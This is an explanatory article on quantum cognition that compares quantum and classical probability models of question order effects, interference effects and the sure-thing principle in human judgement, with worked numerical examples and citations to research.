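# Quantum cognition: the evidence for interference effects in human judgement

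## What ordinary probability requires of human judgements

Quantum cognition is a research programme in psychology that models human judgement and choice with the probability rules of quantum mechanics instead of the ordinary ones. According to *Quantum Cognition* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2022), physicists developed the quantum rules because uncertain information about microscopic particles did not seem to obey the ordinary rules. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed that some human judgements do not obey the ordinary rules either. Their evidence comes from experiments and opinion polls in which, for example, people answer a question differently because another question came before it, or turn down a gamble that they would accept if they knew the outcome of an earlier one, whatever that outcome was.

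The programme borrows quantum theory's rules for assigning probabilities "without the physics", as Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025) put it in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*. It makes no claim about quantum processes in neurons. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (Widdows, Rani and Pothos, 2023) compares this to economists' use of calculus, which does not require them to believe that anyone trades infinitesimal sums of money.

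Researchers disagree about whether the experiments call for rules other than those of ordinary probability. Judging that dispute requires knowing exactly what ordinary probability forbids. It forbids less than it may seem to, because its axioms don't cover how a question affects the person who is asked it.

### The law of total probability

Take a hundred people who answer two yes-no questions, first whether the mayor of their town is honest and then whether the deputy mayor is. With invented numbers, their answers might fall out like this:

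| | Deputy honest | Deputy not honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor honest | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Mayor not honest | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Sixty people trust the mayor, and 45 of them, or 75%, trust the deputy as well. Of the forty who distrust the mayor, only ten, or 25%, trust the deputy. The overall share that trusts the deputy is 55%. One can get that figure by adding up the first column, or by averaging the two percentages and weighting each by the size of its group:

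0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

The law of total probability is the general form of this sum. The probability of an event is the weighted average of its probabilities under each of a set of conditions, and the weights are the probabilities of the conditions. For an event B and a condition A that either holds or does not,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

where P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A.

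An average of this kind cannot lie outside the two numbers being averaged. In the example, if *w* is the share of people who trust the mayor, the share who trust the deputy is 0.25 + 0.50 × *w*. This is 25% if nobody trusts the mayor, 75% if everybody does, and somewhere in between otherwise, so it cannot be 80%. The bound is useful because it holds whatever the weights are, and in many experiments the weights are unknown because they are people's private expectations.

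Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, state the two assumptions behind the formula. The conditions must be exclusive, so that nobody falls under both, and exhaustive, so that everybody falls under one. If twenty respondents had answered "don't know" about the mayor, an average over the yeses and noes would have left them out, and their answers could have moved the overall figure away from that average. Boxes on a form easily meet both assumptions, but states of mind may not. A player who half expects an opponent to cheat belongs neither with the players who are certain the opponent will cheat nor with those who are certain the opponent won't.

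### Why the order should make no difference

The same table can be read from either side. Starting with the mayor, 60% say yes, and 75% of those say yes to the deputy, which makes 45% who trust both. Starting with the deputy, 55% say yes, and 45 out of those 55, about 82%, trust the mayor, which again makes 45%. Both routes end in the same cell. In symbols,

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) = P(B and A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

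A joint distribution gives a probability for every combination of answers, but it does not record which answer came first. Widdows and colleagues describe the underlying idea in terms of sets. One fixed set of people trusts the first politician, another fixed set trusts the second, and the people in the overlap trust both. Whether someone belongs to one set does not depend on whether a pollster has just asked about the other.

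Real polls can come out otherwise, as a 1997 Gallup poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore did. A question order effect is a difference in the joint answers to two questions depending on which is asked first. It does not contradict the equation above. A poll that asks the questions in both orders yields two tables, one from each half of the sample, and the equation holds within each table. Expecting the two tables to match requires the further assumption that both halves drew their answers from the same distribution and that asking the questions did not change it.

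### Interference effects

Now suppose that another hundred people from the same town hear only the question about the deputy, and 65 of them say yes. In the first group 55 did, counting those who had trusted the mayor together with those who had not. If the gap is too large to be chance, it is an interference effect: the answers to B, added up over the answers to an earlier A, differ from the answers to B asked alone. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, give the definition in this form. For some answer *b*,

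P(B = *b*, asked alone) ≠ the sum, over every answer *a*, of P(A = *a*, then B = *b*)

The term "interference" comes from quantum physics, where it refers to what happens between the parts of a superposition, a state that combines several possibilities without amounting to any one of them. Tull and Ozawa warn readers not to confuse that meaning with the one used here, where an interference effect is a difference between two sets of percentages. Such a difference would appear if the question about the mayor reminded respondents of a scandal at the town hall, and explaining it would not require quantum theory.

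If respondents do not know what they will be asked next, an interference effect always implies a question order effect, but an order effect can occur without interference. A later question cannot alter an answer already given, so the deputy question gets the same answers when it comes first as when it is asked alone. If the joint answers were also the same in both orders, the deputy question would get those same answers when it came second, and there would be no interference. An order effect without interference would occur if, for example, half the respondents said yes to each question in either order, but each person's two answers always agreed in one order and agreed only half the time in the other. The joint answers would then depend on the order, while the total for each question stayed at 50%.

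### Whether asking changes the mind

Any model of someone answering questions needs a mental state, hidden from the researcher, and a rule for each question that gives both the answer and the state afterwards. Tull and Ozawa call such a rule an instrument, a term from quantum information theory. In a Bayesian model, answering a question reveals information about the state but never changes it. The answer can still be random, since a given state may produce "yes" with probability 0.7. Tull and Ozawa prove that the answers to all the questions in such a model have a single joint distribution, whatever order the questions are asked in, so the model can produce neither question order effects nor interference effects.

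It is reasonable to assume that answering a question leaves a person's beliefs unchanged. Pothos and Busemeyer explain why with Linda, a fictional woman whom participants in a famous experiment read about. Someone who answers the question "Is Linda a feminist?" draws on what they already know about her. Their answer gives them no new evidence, so it should not change their beliefs or their later answers. A gambler who learns that the last bet was a win, by contrast, does have new evidence. Pothos and Busemeyer also cite work in which answering does seem to change what people think. In a hypothetical legal case, for instance, participants' opinions of the arguments shifted to fit the verdict they had reached.

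Ordinary probability can accommodate such changes. A classical model, in the wide sense, is any model that uses ordinary probability, including one in which a question changes the state of the mind, by a fixed rule or by chance. Tull and Ozawa give a simple example in which a mind has two states, *yes* and *no*. The answer to question A is the current state, which stays the same. The answer to question B is also the current state, but the state then flips. Suppose the mind starts in *yes*. If A comes first, both answers are yes. If B comes first, the answer to B is yes, the state flips, and the answer to A is no. The probability of two yeses is thus 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which is the largest possible order effect. The model also shows interference, because the answer to A is yes when A is asked alone and no when it is asked after B. The model is absurd as a theory of the mind,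 but every probability in it obeys the ordinary rules.

Any finding therefore raises three separate questions: whether the effect is real, whether it excludes Bayesian models, and whether it excludes every classical model. A real interference effect excludes Bayesian models but leaves open whether some other classical model could explain it. Tull and Ozawa observe that most of the literature has compared quantum models only with Bayesian ones, so the claim that "classical probability" cannot explain a result often amounts to the narrower claim that a Bayesian model cannot. The narrower claim still has some weight, because Bayesian models are generally simpler and have fewer parameters, whereas a classical model in which questions may change the state in any way can fit many results after the fact and may predict few of them beforehand.

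### The sure-thing principle

The other rule in this debate, the sure-thing principle, concerns choice. It says that someone who would act if an event happened, and would also act if it did not, should act even when they do not know which. The American statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in 1954 with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was. He should therefore buy even though he does not know who will win. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later showed that the principle holds only if the act does not affect the chances of the event. If buying the property made the less welcome candidate more likely to win, the businessman's reasoning would fail.

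Savage's principle concerns one person's preferences and does not involve probabilities. The law of total probability is arithmetic that applies to any events, and is not a rule about how to act. A businessman who would buy under either president but will not buy tonight violates Savage's principle without violating the law of total probability, because he can consistently be certain to buy once he knows the result and certain not to buy before then.

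Writers on quantum cognition often conflate the sure-thing principle with the law of total probability. Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, call the principle "just a psychological version of the law of total probability". Widdows and colleagues present the law as the same principle in mathematical terms, and Pothos and Busemeyer treat an experimental violation of the principle as a violation of the law. Both rules draw a conclusion about an unknown case from two known ones, but Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, constructed two small populations to show that they differ. Everyone in these populations has played one round of a gamble and must decide whether to play another.

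| | After learning of a win | After learning of a loss | Without knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First population** | | | |
| Half the people | play | decline | decline |
| The other half | decline | play | decline |
| Share who play | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **Second population** | | | |
| Half the people | play | play | decline |
| The other half | decline | decline | play |
| Share who play | 50% | 50% | 50% |

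The sure-thing principle applies only to people who would make the same choice after a win as after a loss. The first population has no such people, so nobody in it breaks the principle, yet the share who play falls from 50% to zero when the outcome is unknown. In the second population everyone breaks the principle, half by declining and half by playing when the outcome is unknown, and the share who play is the same after a win, after a loss and when the outcome is unknown. A group rate that drops below both of the others therefore doesn't prove that anyone chose inconsistently, nor does an unchanged rate prove that everyone chose consistently. Whether the drop in the first population breaks the law of total probability depends on whether learning that one has won is mathematically the same as having won.

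### Within-subject and between-subject designs

The design of the experiment determines how much of that table a researcher sees. In a between-subject design, each participant goes through one condition, and the researcher compares groups, which random assignment should make alike in other respects. For the gamble, this design yields only the rows of percentages. In a within-subject design, each participant goes through all the conditions, so the researcher sees each person's three choices and can count the people who break the sure-thing principle. Because the principle is a rule about individuals, a within-subject design is the natural way to test it.

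Someone who faces three versions of the same gamble may remember the earlier choice and try to be consistent with it, or may guess what the experimenter is after. Researchers usually vary the order of the conditions between participants, which spreads this carry-over across the conditions but does not remove it. Carry-over is a nuisance in most fields, but here it is also the object of study, because an interference effect is an influence of one answer on the next. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, looked at experiments in economics and psychology that tested the same people in every condition, different people in each, or both, and found that the results sometimes agreed and sometimes did not.

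A test for interference combines the two designs. The answers to A and then B come from the same people, but the answers to B alone have to come from people who have not just answered A. A single question, such as the one about the deputy mayor, therefore needs a second group. When there are many interchangeable items, such as photographs of strangers, the same person can judge some in one condition and the rest in the other. In both cases the researcher compares rates, over people or over items, and cannot observe how a person who answered A and then B about an item would have answered B alone.

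## The quantum account: beliefs as superposed states that interfere

In the quantum account, answering a question often creates a belief instead of reporting one. A person may have no settled view of the deputy mayor until a pollster asks, and forming a view then changes how the person approaches the next question. *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2013) lists several older psychological theories in which order or context also affects judgement. The quantum models add an exact rule, based on the geometry of vectors, for how answering one question affects the next.

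### Origins

Psychology and physics may have borrowed from each other. In 1890 the psychologist William James described people whose consciousness splits into parts that ignore each other, and he called these parts "complementary". In the late 1920s the physicist Niels Bohr used the same word for measurements that can't be made together but are both needed for a full description. Pothos and Busemeyer write that Bohr took the idea from James, but Wang and Busemeyer (2015) report in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* that historians still disagree about this. Bohr expected the idea to be useful in psychology, but he never built a model of thinking.

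Quantum models of cognition began to appear in the 1990s. Diederik Aerts and Sven Aerts applied quantum statistics to psychological studies of decisions in 1995, and later researchers included Robert Bordley, Andrei Khrennikov and Harald Atmanspacher. Jerome Busemeyer and his colleagues published a quantum model of decision making in 2006, and Emmanuel Pothos and Busemeyer published one of the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2009. Busemeyer and Peter Bruza published a textbook in 2012.

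These researchers do not all mean the same thing by a quantum model. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* summarises the work of Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi, who trace the probabilities to fluctuations in the situation in which someone answers, about which the observer lacks information. Busemeyer, Pothos and Wang usually treat an answer as a projection, a geometric operation. Khrennikov now regards that as too narrow. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa, 2025) describes projections as the first stage of the field and argues for a wider class of instruments, because projections cannot reproduce certain effects in combination. Most published models still use projections, which are the simplest case.

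### States, answers and projections

Take the question of whether the deputy mayor is honest, and draw two axes at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no". The belief state is an arrow of length 1 that starts where the axes cross. If it lies along the "yes" axis, the person is certain to say yes. If it points somewhere between the axes, either answer is possible. In symbols,

|ψ⟩ = *a* |yes⟩ + *b* |no⟩

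where the brackets mark a vector, and the numbers *a* and *b*, the amplitudes, measure how far the arrow reaches along each axis. A state of this kind, with some amplitude on both answers, is a superposition of them.

The probability of a "yes" is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the "yes" axis, found by dropping a perpendicular from the arrow's tip. This gives *a*². The probability of a "no" is *b*², and by Pythagoras's theorem the two add up to 1. Gleason's theorem shows that, in spaces of three or more dimensions, no rule other than squaring gives probabilities that add up properly for every set of mutually exclusive answers.

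Once the person has said yes, the state lies on the "yes" axis, and the model stretches it back to length 1. If the pollster immediately repeats the question, the answer is certain to be yes again, because the axes are at right angles and an arrow on one has no projection onto the other. Larger models follow the same steps, but an answer occupies a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace instead of a line, since "honest" can cover many more specific beliefs.

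A question about the mayor needs its own axes. If they lie in the same plane as the deputy's axes but at a slant to them, no arrow can lie on both a mayor axis and a deputy axis, so a person who is certain about one politician must be uncertain about the other. The two questions are then incompatible, which means that the result depends on the order of the projections. The smaller the angle between the two "yes" axes, the more likely someone who has just said yes to one question is to say yes to the other.

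The modeller can also treat the questions as compatible by using a four-dimensional space with one axis for each combination of answers. The order of the questions then makes no difference, and the answers follow ordinary probability. Quantum probability thus includes ordinary probability as a special case, and the modeller has to decide which questions are compatible before making any predictions.

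### One pair of answers in two orders

Tull and Ozawa give a small example, which they take from Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook. It has two yes-no questions, A and B, which could be the questions about the mayor and the deputy. The axes for A are the axes for B turned through 45 degrees:

|A yes⟩ = (|B yes⟩ + |B no⟩) / √2

|A no⟩ = (|B yes⟩ − |B no⟩) / √2

The person starts in the state

|*s*⟩ = 0.837 |B yes⟩ + 0.548 |B no⟩

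If B is the only question, the probability of a "yes" is 0.837², or 0.70. The arrow lies 33 degrees from the "B yes" axis and 12 degrees from the "A yes" axis.

Now consider the probability that the person says yes to A and no to B. When A comes first, the projection onto "A yes" has length (0.837 + 0.548) / √2 = 0.979, which makes the probability of a "yes" 0.96. The state now lies on the "A yes" axis, halfway between the two B axes, so the probability of a "no" to B is one half. The pair of answers therefore has probability 0.48. When B comes first, the probability of a "no" is 0.548², or 0.30. From there the probability of a "yes" to A is again one half, and the same pair of answers has probability 0.15. The other combinations follow in the same way:

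| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A, yes to B | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| No to A, no to B | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The two orders give different probabilities because the arrow loses more length in one than in the other. The starting state is far from "B no", so projecting it there first shortens the arrow to 0.548, and then projecting it onto "A yes" shortens it to 0.387. In the other order, the arrow's length is 0.979 after "A yes" and 0.692 after "B no". Squaring the final lengths gives the probabilities, 0.15 and 0.48.

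The example is too simple to be a serious model of opinions. The first answer erases the original state, so everyone who says yes to A has the same chance of then saying yes to B, whatever they thought beforehand. And because that chance depends only on the angle between the two axes, it must equal the chance of saying yes to A after saying yes to B. Real answers need not have this symmetry. Models with more dimensions avoid these restrictions but have more parameters to specify.

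### Where the interference term comes from

The table also contains an interference effect. The probability of a "yes" to B is 0.70 when B is the only question, but only 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 when A comes before it. To see where the other 0.20 went, think of two routes from the starting state to "B yes", one through "A yes" and one through "A no". Each route has an amplitude, the product of the amplitudes of its two steps:

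through "A yes": 0.979 × 0.707 = 0.692

through "A no": 0.204 × 0.707 = 0.145

If nobody has asked the person about A, both answers to A are still possible, so the model adds the amplitudes and squares the sum, which gives (0.692 + 0.145)² = 0.70. If the person has answered A, the state has already settled on one answer, so the model squares each amplitude separately and adds the squares, which gives 0.692² + 0.145² = 0.50. The difference is the cross term from squaring the sum, 2 × 0.692 × 0.145 = 0.20.

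In general, amplitudes can be complex numbers. Each of these has a size and a direction, like an arrow on a sheet of paper, and two of them can partly or wholly cancel. The squared size of a complex number is the number multiplied by its conjugate, its mirror image, which a star denotes. For two amplitudes *a* and *b*,

|*a* + *b*|² = (*a* + *b*)(*a*\* + *b*\*) = |*a*|² + |*b*|² + *ab*\* + *a*\**b*

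The last two terms add up to twice the product of the sizes times the cosine of the angle θ between the arrows, so

|*a* + *b*|² = |*a*|² + |*b*|² + 2|*a*||*b*| cos θ

The squares |*a*|² and |*b*|² are the two parts of the law of total probability, P(A) × P(B | A) and P(not A) × P(B | not A). The remainder is the interference term. It is largest when the arrows point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and most negative when they point in opposite directions. Suppose A has a probability of one half, and B has a probability of one half whether or not A holds. Ordinary probability then requires the overall probability of B to be one half. Both amplitudes have size 0.5, so the interference term can range from −0.5 to +0.5, and the quantum probability of B from 0 to 1. A researcher who chooses θ after seeing the data can therefore match many results, so such a match is weak evidence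 for the model.

Interference can also arise between compatible questions if the person thinks before answering. Quantum models represent thinking as a rotation of the state, which changes the amplitudes but keeps its length at 1. Pothos and Busemeyer give the example of a woman who wonders whether she is happy while waiting for a review that will decide whether she keeps her job. Before she starts thinking, her state obeys the law of total probability. The rotation then mixes the amplitudes, and a cross term can appear when the model squares them. If the term is negative, she may be happy on learning that she has kept the job, because of the money, and happy on learning that she has lost it, because she dislikes the work, yet unhappy while she does not know, because the two reasons cancel out. If she learns the result before reflecting on her happiness, the interference disappears. Quantum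 models of the two-stage gamble and the Prisoner's Dilemma work this way.

### Superposition and ignorance

A person in the state *s* has a 70% chance of saying yes to B. Another person might have a definite opinion about B that the researcher doesn't know, and to which the researcher assigns a 70% chance of being "yes" and a 30% chance of being "no". Physicists call this case a mixture. Asking about B cannot distinguish a mixture from the superposition, since both give a 70% chance of "yes" and a 30% chance of "no".

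A question about A distinguishes the superposition from the mixture. The person in the superposition says yes to A with probability 0.96. In the mixture, either definite opinion about B lies at 45 degrees to the A axes, so the probability of a "yes" to A is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5, which is 0.50. A superposition is therefore more than ignorance about which opinion the person holds. Once someone in the state *s* has answered B, a researcher describes them with this same mixture without knowing or using the answer, which is why answering the earlier question removes the interference.

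Pothos and Busemeyer describe someone in a superposition as having a tendency towards each answer but no answer yet. They find this puzzling for a particle, which one expects to be in a definite place, but natural for an ambivalent person. They also use the Kochen–Specker theorem from quantum mechanics to argue that a superposition cannot conceal a definite answer. However, the theorem applies only to spaces of three or more dimensions, and it rules out only hidden answers that stay the same whatever other questions accompany them. It does not rule out a mind that is always in some definite state and changes when it answers, and a classical model of that kind can also produce the probabilities 0.48 and 0.15.

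### Why its proponents prefer it

The main argument for the approach is its range. Pothos and Busemeyer compare the axioms of a probability theory to a team whose members constrain one another. Psychologists who explain judgements by separate rules of thumb can adjust each rule without touching the others, whereas a quantum modeller who changes the angle between two axes changes every prediction that involves them. Projection and interference yield models of opinion polls, gambles, judgements about the fictional Linda, and how people weigh evidence. In one study, medical practitioners judged whether a patient had a disease from two kinds of clinical information, and they gave more weight to whichever came last. Jennifer Trueblood and Busemeyer found in 2011 that a quantum model fitted these judgements better than a standard model of belief updating with the same number of free parameters.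 Other classical models might do better than the standard one.

Quantum theory's breadth is less impressive if each new effect requires new assumptions. *A quantum of truth?* (2013), a commentary on Pothos and Busemeyer's article, argues that quantum theory has the same arbitrariness they find in other approaches, and that it appears to make a counterintuitive prediction about several judgements in a row. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, which defends the approach, also warns that the additional parameters may fit the data without explaining them.

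That warning has led some researchers to look for a reason why minds should follow quantum rules, and the most common suggestion is that treating questions as incompatible saves effort. Two yes-no questions require four dimensions if they are compatible but only two if they are not. Ten questions require 1,024 if they are compatible and still only two if they are not. Wang and Busemeyer propose that people use the smaller representation for unfamiliar combinations of questions and build the larger one with experience. They cite two field experiments from the American presidential campaigns of 1988 and 1992, in which question order effects on political opinions weakened as the election approached. But opinions may also have become firmer during the campaign, and a classical model in which firm beliefs are harder to shift would predict the same decline. A person could also save effort by treating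 the ten questions as unrelated and using ordinary probability for each, so the count of dimensions does not by itself favour quantum rules.

Some predictions of the quantum model do not depend on adjustable numbers. One is the QQ equality. If both questions are projections and nothing else happens between them, the share of people who give the same answer to both questions must be the same in either order, for any starting state and any angles. In the example above, that share is 0.50 in both orders. Wang and Busemeyer report strong support for the equality from more than 70 national surveys in the United States. This is better evidence for the model than a fitted phase, since the data could easily have violated the equality.

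Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making* that psychologists do not yet know why the mathematics should suit human thought. They allow that people may use separate rules of thumb that only sometimes resemble quantum theory.

### Whether such judgements can be rational

If people do follow quantum rules, they may be making a mistake. The usual argument is that they would accept bets that together lose them money whatever happens. Suppose someone who has read about Linda gives a probability of 10% to her being a bank teller and 20% to her being a bank teller and a feminist. They would value a ticket that pays $100 if Linda is a bank teller at $10, and a ticket that pays $100 if she is both at $20. A bookmaker sells them the second ticket for $20 and buys the first from them for $10, which leaves them $10 down. If Linda is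 both, the payments on the two tickets cancel, and if she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays, so in either case they lose the $10. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, they also owe the bookmaker $100.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Dutch book theorem, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, shows that people whose betting odds obey ordinary probability are safe from such bets. Many psychologists therefore treat ordinary probability as the standard of rational judgement.

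*The rational status of quantum cognition* (Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2017) argues that quantum probabilities give the same protection against a certain loss. Safe betting odds must lie between 0 and 1, equal 1 for a certain event, add up for events that exclude each other, and follow the usual ratio for bets that depend on an earlier event. Quantum probabilities meet all of these requirements as long as the order of the questions is fixed. To cover judgements like the one about Linda, the paper treats "Is she a bank teller?" as one question when it stands alone and as a different question when it comes with "Is she a feminist?". The two tickets then concern different events. The ticket for the combination can pay when the other does not, which would leave the bettor $90 ahead, so the loss is no longer certain.

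This defence depends on separating the two questions, but Pothos and colleagues point out that ordinary probability can separate them too. They claim a narrower advantage for quantum theory, which is that it specifies how the two versions of a question are related, through the angles between subspaces, whereas a classical modeller usually has to add the relation after seeing the data.

To find out whether people treat the question as two different questions, the researchers recruited 1,838 participants online and divided them into six groups. One group saw only the question of how many out of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers. Another group saw it on the same screen as the questions about being a feminist and about being both. The average estimates, converted back from the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, were about 9 women in the first group and 11 in the second. Another story,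 about a man called Bill, gave a difference of similar size. In a third, about a girl waiting for a bus, participants who saw another question about a lost kitten expected about 15 girls to be scared, while those who saw one about a car out of control expected about 21. All three differences were statistically significant but small. They show that the surrounding questions influence the estimate, which could happen even if people understood "bank teller" in the same way throughout. The researchers call the result only suggestive.

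The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman raised a more basic objection. In any real world, he wrote, there is "the equivalent of a registry for people" that settles whether Linda is a bank teller. A bookmaker who settles bets by that registry will make money from anyone who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Pothos and colleagues accept this and conclude that the judgement about Linda is a fallacy after all.

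They argue that similar judgements can be correct when asking a question changes what it asks about. In their example, a baby sleeps on her front with probability 0.9 and stays in the same position all night unless disturbed. The probability of finding her on her back at eleven is then 0.1. If her parents check on her at ten, however, she wakes and is likely to roll over. The probability of finding her on her front at ten and on her back at eleven is therefore much higher than 0.1, and a parent who bets accordingly is right. Ordinary probability theory leads to the same bet once the parent distinguishes a night with a check at ten from a night without one. The example shows that some judgements that look like fallacies can be correct, but not that anyone needs quantum probability to make them.

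In their 2021 review, Pothos and colleagues also separate correctness from rationality. Someone who answers yes to every question as a rule can follow that rule correctly without being rational, and the same is true of someone who follows quantum rules. Pothos and colleagues still classify the judgement about Linda as irrational, but suggest that the error may lie in treating compatible questions as incompatible, perhaps to save effort, rather than in the reasoning that follows. The 2017 paper cites some evidence for this from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who score well on it are more likely to treat questions as compatible.

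## The classical account: answering changes the mind, and reports are noisy

Ordinary probability can account for question order effects and interference effects if answering a question changes the state of the mind. It can also account for many mistaken estimates of probability if people reason correctly from memory but make random errors. A critic of quantum cognition can hold both views, since the first explains how one answer affects the next and the second explains why a single answer may be inaccurate.

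### A classical model for any sequence of answers

The two-state mind that flips whenever it answers question B shows that a classical model can produce an order effect. Tull and Ozawa prove that classical models can produce any possible order effect. For any set of questions, asked in any orders, a Markov model can exactly reproduce any percentages of people giving each string of answers, as long as later questions do not affect earlier answers. In a Markov model, the mind is always in one definite state, which the researcher cannot see. Each question moves the mind at random to a new state, with chances that depend only on the question and the current state, and the new state determines the answer.

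Two questions are enough to show the construction. In the invented town, 60% of the people who heard the question about the mayor first said yes. Of those who said yes, 75% then said yes about the deputy, as did 25% of those who said no. Suppose another group heard about the deputy first and 65% said yes. Of those who said yes, 80% then said yes about the mayor, as did 20% of those who said no. A model with a blank starting state, a "yes" state and a "no" state reproduces both sets of answers. The table gives the chance that a question moves the mind to "yes"; otherwise it moves to "no".

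| State before the question | Question about the mayor | Question about the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The model uses only ordinary probability, but it produces both an order effect and an interference effect. If the question about the mayor comes first, the probability of two yeses is 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.45. If the question about the deputy comes first, it is 0.65 × 0.80, or 0.52, which is the order effect. The interference effect is that the probability of a "yes" about the deputy is 0.55 when that question comes second and 0.65 when it is asked alone.

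With different entries, the same table reproduces the quantum example in which the axes for A and B lie 45 degrees apart. The blank row becomes 0.96 for A and 0.70 for B, and the other four entries become 0.50. Without using amplitudes, the model then gives all eight joint probabilities, including 0.48 and 0.15, and the drop in "yes" answers to B from 0.70 to 0.50.

With three or more questions, the last answer alone may not be enough to predict the next one, so Tull and Ozawa let the state be the whole list of questions and answers so far. Suppose the third question is about the police chief. The chance of moving from "mayor yes, deputy yes" to "mayor yes, deputy yes, chief no" is the share of people who gave all three answers, divided by the share who gave the first two. When one multiplies the chances along the list, everything cancels except the last share. For answers *x*, *y* and *z*,

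P(*x*) × [P(*x*, *y*) / P(*x*)] × [P(*x*, *y*, *z*) / P(*x*, *y*)] = P(*x*, *y*, *z*)

which is the percentage in the data.

The division works only if the share who gave the first two answers is the same whichever question comes third. If 45% trusted both the mayor and the deputy when the question about the police chief came next, but 50% did when the one about the fire chief came next, the recipe would fail. So would every other model in which questions act one after another, including the quantum ones. Tull and Ozawa call the condition "no-signalling from the future". A well-run experiment should meet it, unless participants know in advance which questions are coming. An experiment with only two questions, asked in both orders, meets it automatically, because only one question can follow each opening question.

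### What the construction costs

The number of states grows quickly with the number of questions. Two yes-no questions need three states. The general recipe uses 31 for three questions in all six orders, and 249 for four questions in all 24 orders.

A more serious problem is that the model has as many adjustable numbers as the data have independent percentages. The table above has six entries, and the two polls supply six percentages, three for each order. With three questions asked in every order, both counts rise to 39. The model would have fitted just as well if the polls had come out differently, so the fit is no evidence that minds work this way. Tull and Ozawa acknowledge that such models "essentially encode the entire probability distributions of the data".

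When the three-state model does predict something new, it predicts poorly. Suppose a pollster asks about the mayor twice in a row. Someone who has just said yes is in the "yes" state, which does not record what the question was, so the chance of a second yes is 0.80. One in five of these people would therefore reverse themselves within seconds. Tull and Ozawa's nine-state model can prevent this because they built it to give sensible repeated answers. In that model, the mind has a slot for each question, which is empty, "yes" or "no", and an answer stays in its slot once it is there.

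Other classical models have more psychological content. In 2021, Ozawa and Khrennikov published one for the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore. They wrote it in the language of quantum instruments, but Tull and Ozawa show that it is equivalent to a classical model in which nothing is random after the start. Each respondent begins with an opinion of Clinton, an opinion of Gore and one of three dispositions. After answering about the first politician, some respondents keep their opinion of the second, others make it match the answer they just gave, and the rest switch it to the opposite. Two yes-or-no opinions and three dispositions make twelve possible starting states, and a suitable mix of respondents matches the poll with an error of 0.75%.

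The mix has eleven adjustable proportions, more than the six percentages in the poll, so the close match is not impressive in itself. But the model does rule out some results, since a respondent who answers about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again must repeat the first answer. The model also satisfies the QQ equality, because the same people give the same answer to both questions in either order. They are the people who align their opinions and those who already had matching opinions and leave them alone.

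### Noise in estimates of probability

A change of state explains how one answer affects another, but people also give odd probabilities when they estimate a single event. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, explain many of these errors with a model they call "probability theory plus noise". To estimate how likely an event is, a person draws a random sample of cases from memory, counts those in which the event occurred, and divides by the sample size. This is a correct way to estimate a probability, but the person misreads each case with some probability *d*, less than one half, taking an occurrence for a non-occurrence or the reverse.

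Suppose that 20 out of every 100 November days in someone's memory were rainy, and that *d* is 0.1. Of the 20 rainy days, the person counts 18 as rainy and misses two. Of the 80 dry days, the person wrongly counts eight as rainy. The total is 26, so the average estimate is 26% instead of 20%. In general, the person counts a case as A either because it is A and they read it correctly, or because it is not A and they misread it:

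average estimate = (1 − *d*) × P(A) + *d* × (1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2*d*) × P(A) + *d*

Random errors bias the average estimate towards 50%, even though occurrences and non-occurrences are equally likely to be misread. When an event is rare, there are more non-occurrences to misread than occurrences, so the average estimate is too high. When an event is common, the average estimate is too low, so a true 80% becomes 74%. Only an event with a probability of one half is estimated correctly on average.

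The formula gives the average over many estimates, which doesn't depend on sample size. Individual estimates vary around that average, and they vary more when the sample is small. The standard deviation of the estimated chance of rain would be about 14 percentage points with ten remembered days and about 4 with a hundred. For events that have never happened, Costello and colleagues suppose that people imagine possible outcomes and count those instead. They cite evidence that remembering the past and imagining the future are similar processes.

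The model predicts that some combinations of estimates will obey ordinary probability even though the separate estimates do not. Suppose that rain has a probability of 0.2, wind 0.4, both together 0.1, and at least one of them 0.5. With *d* at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.26, 0.42, 0.18 and 0.50. Ordinary probability requires that

P(rain) + P(wind) − P(both) − P(either) = 0

and the estimates give 0.26 + 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.50, which is indeed zero. Each estimate contains one *d*, and two plus signs cancel two minus signs. Now take another rule:

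P(rain with wind) + P(rain without wind) − P(rain) = 0

Rain without wind also has a probability of 0.1, so the estimates give 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.26 = 0.10. This calculation adds *d* twice and subtracts it once, so the result is too high by *d*. The same happens if one splits the windy days into days with and without rain.

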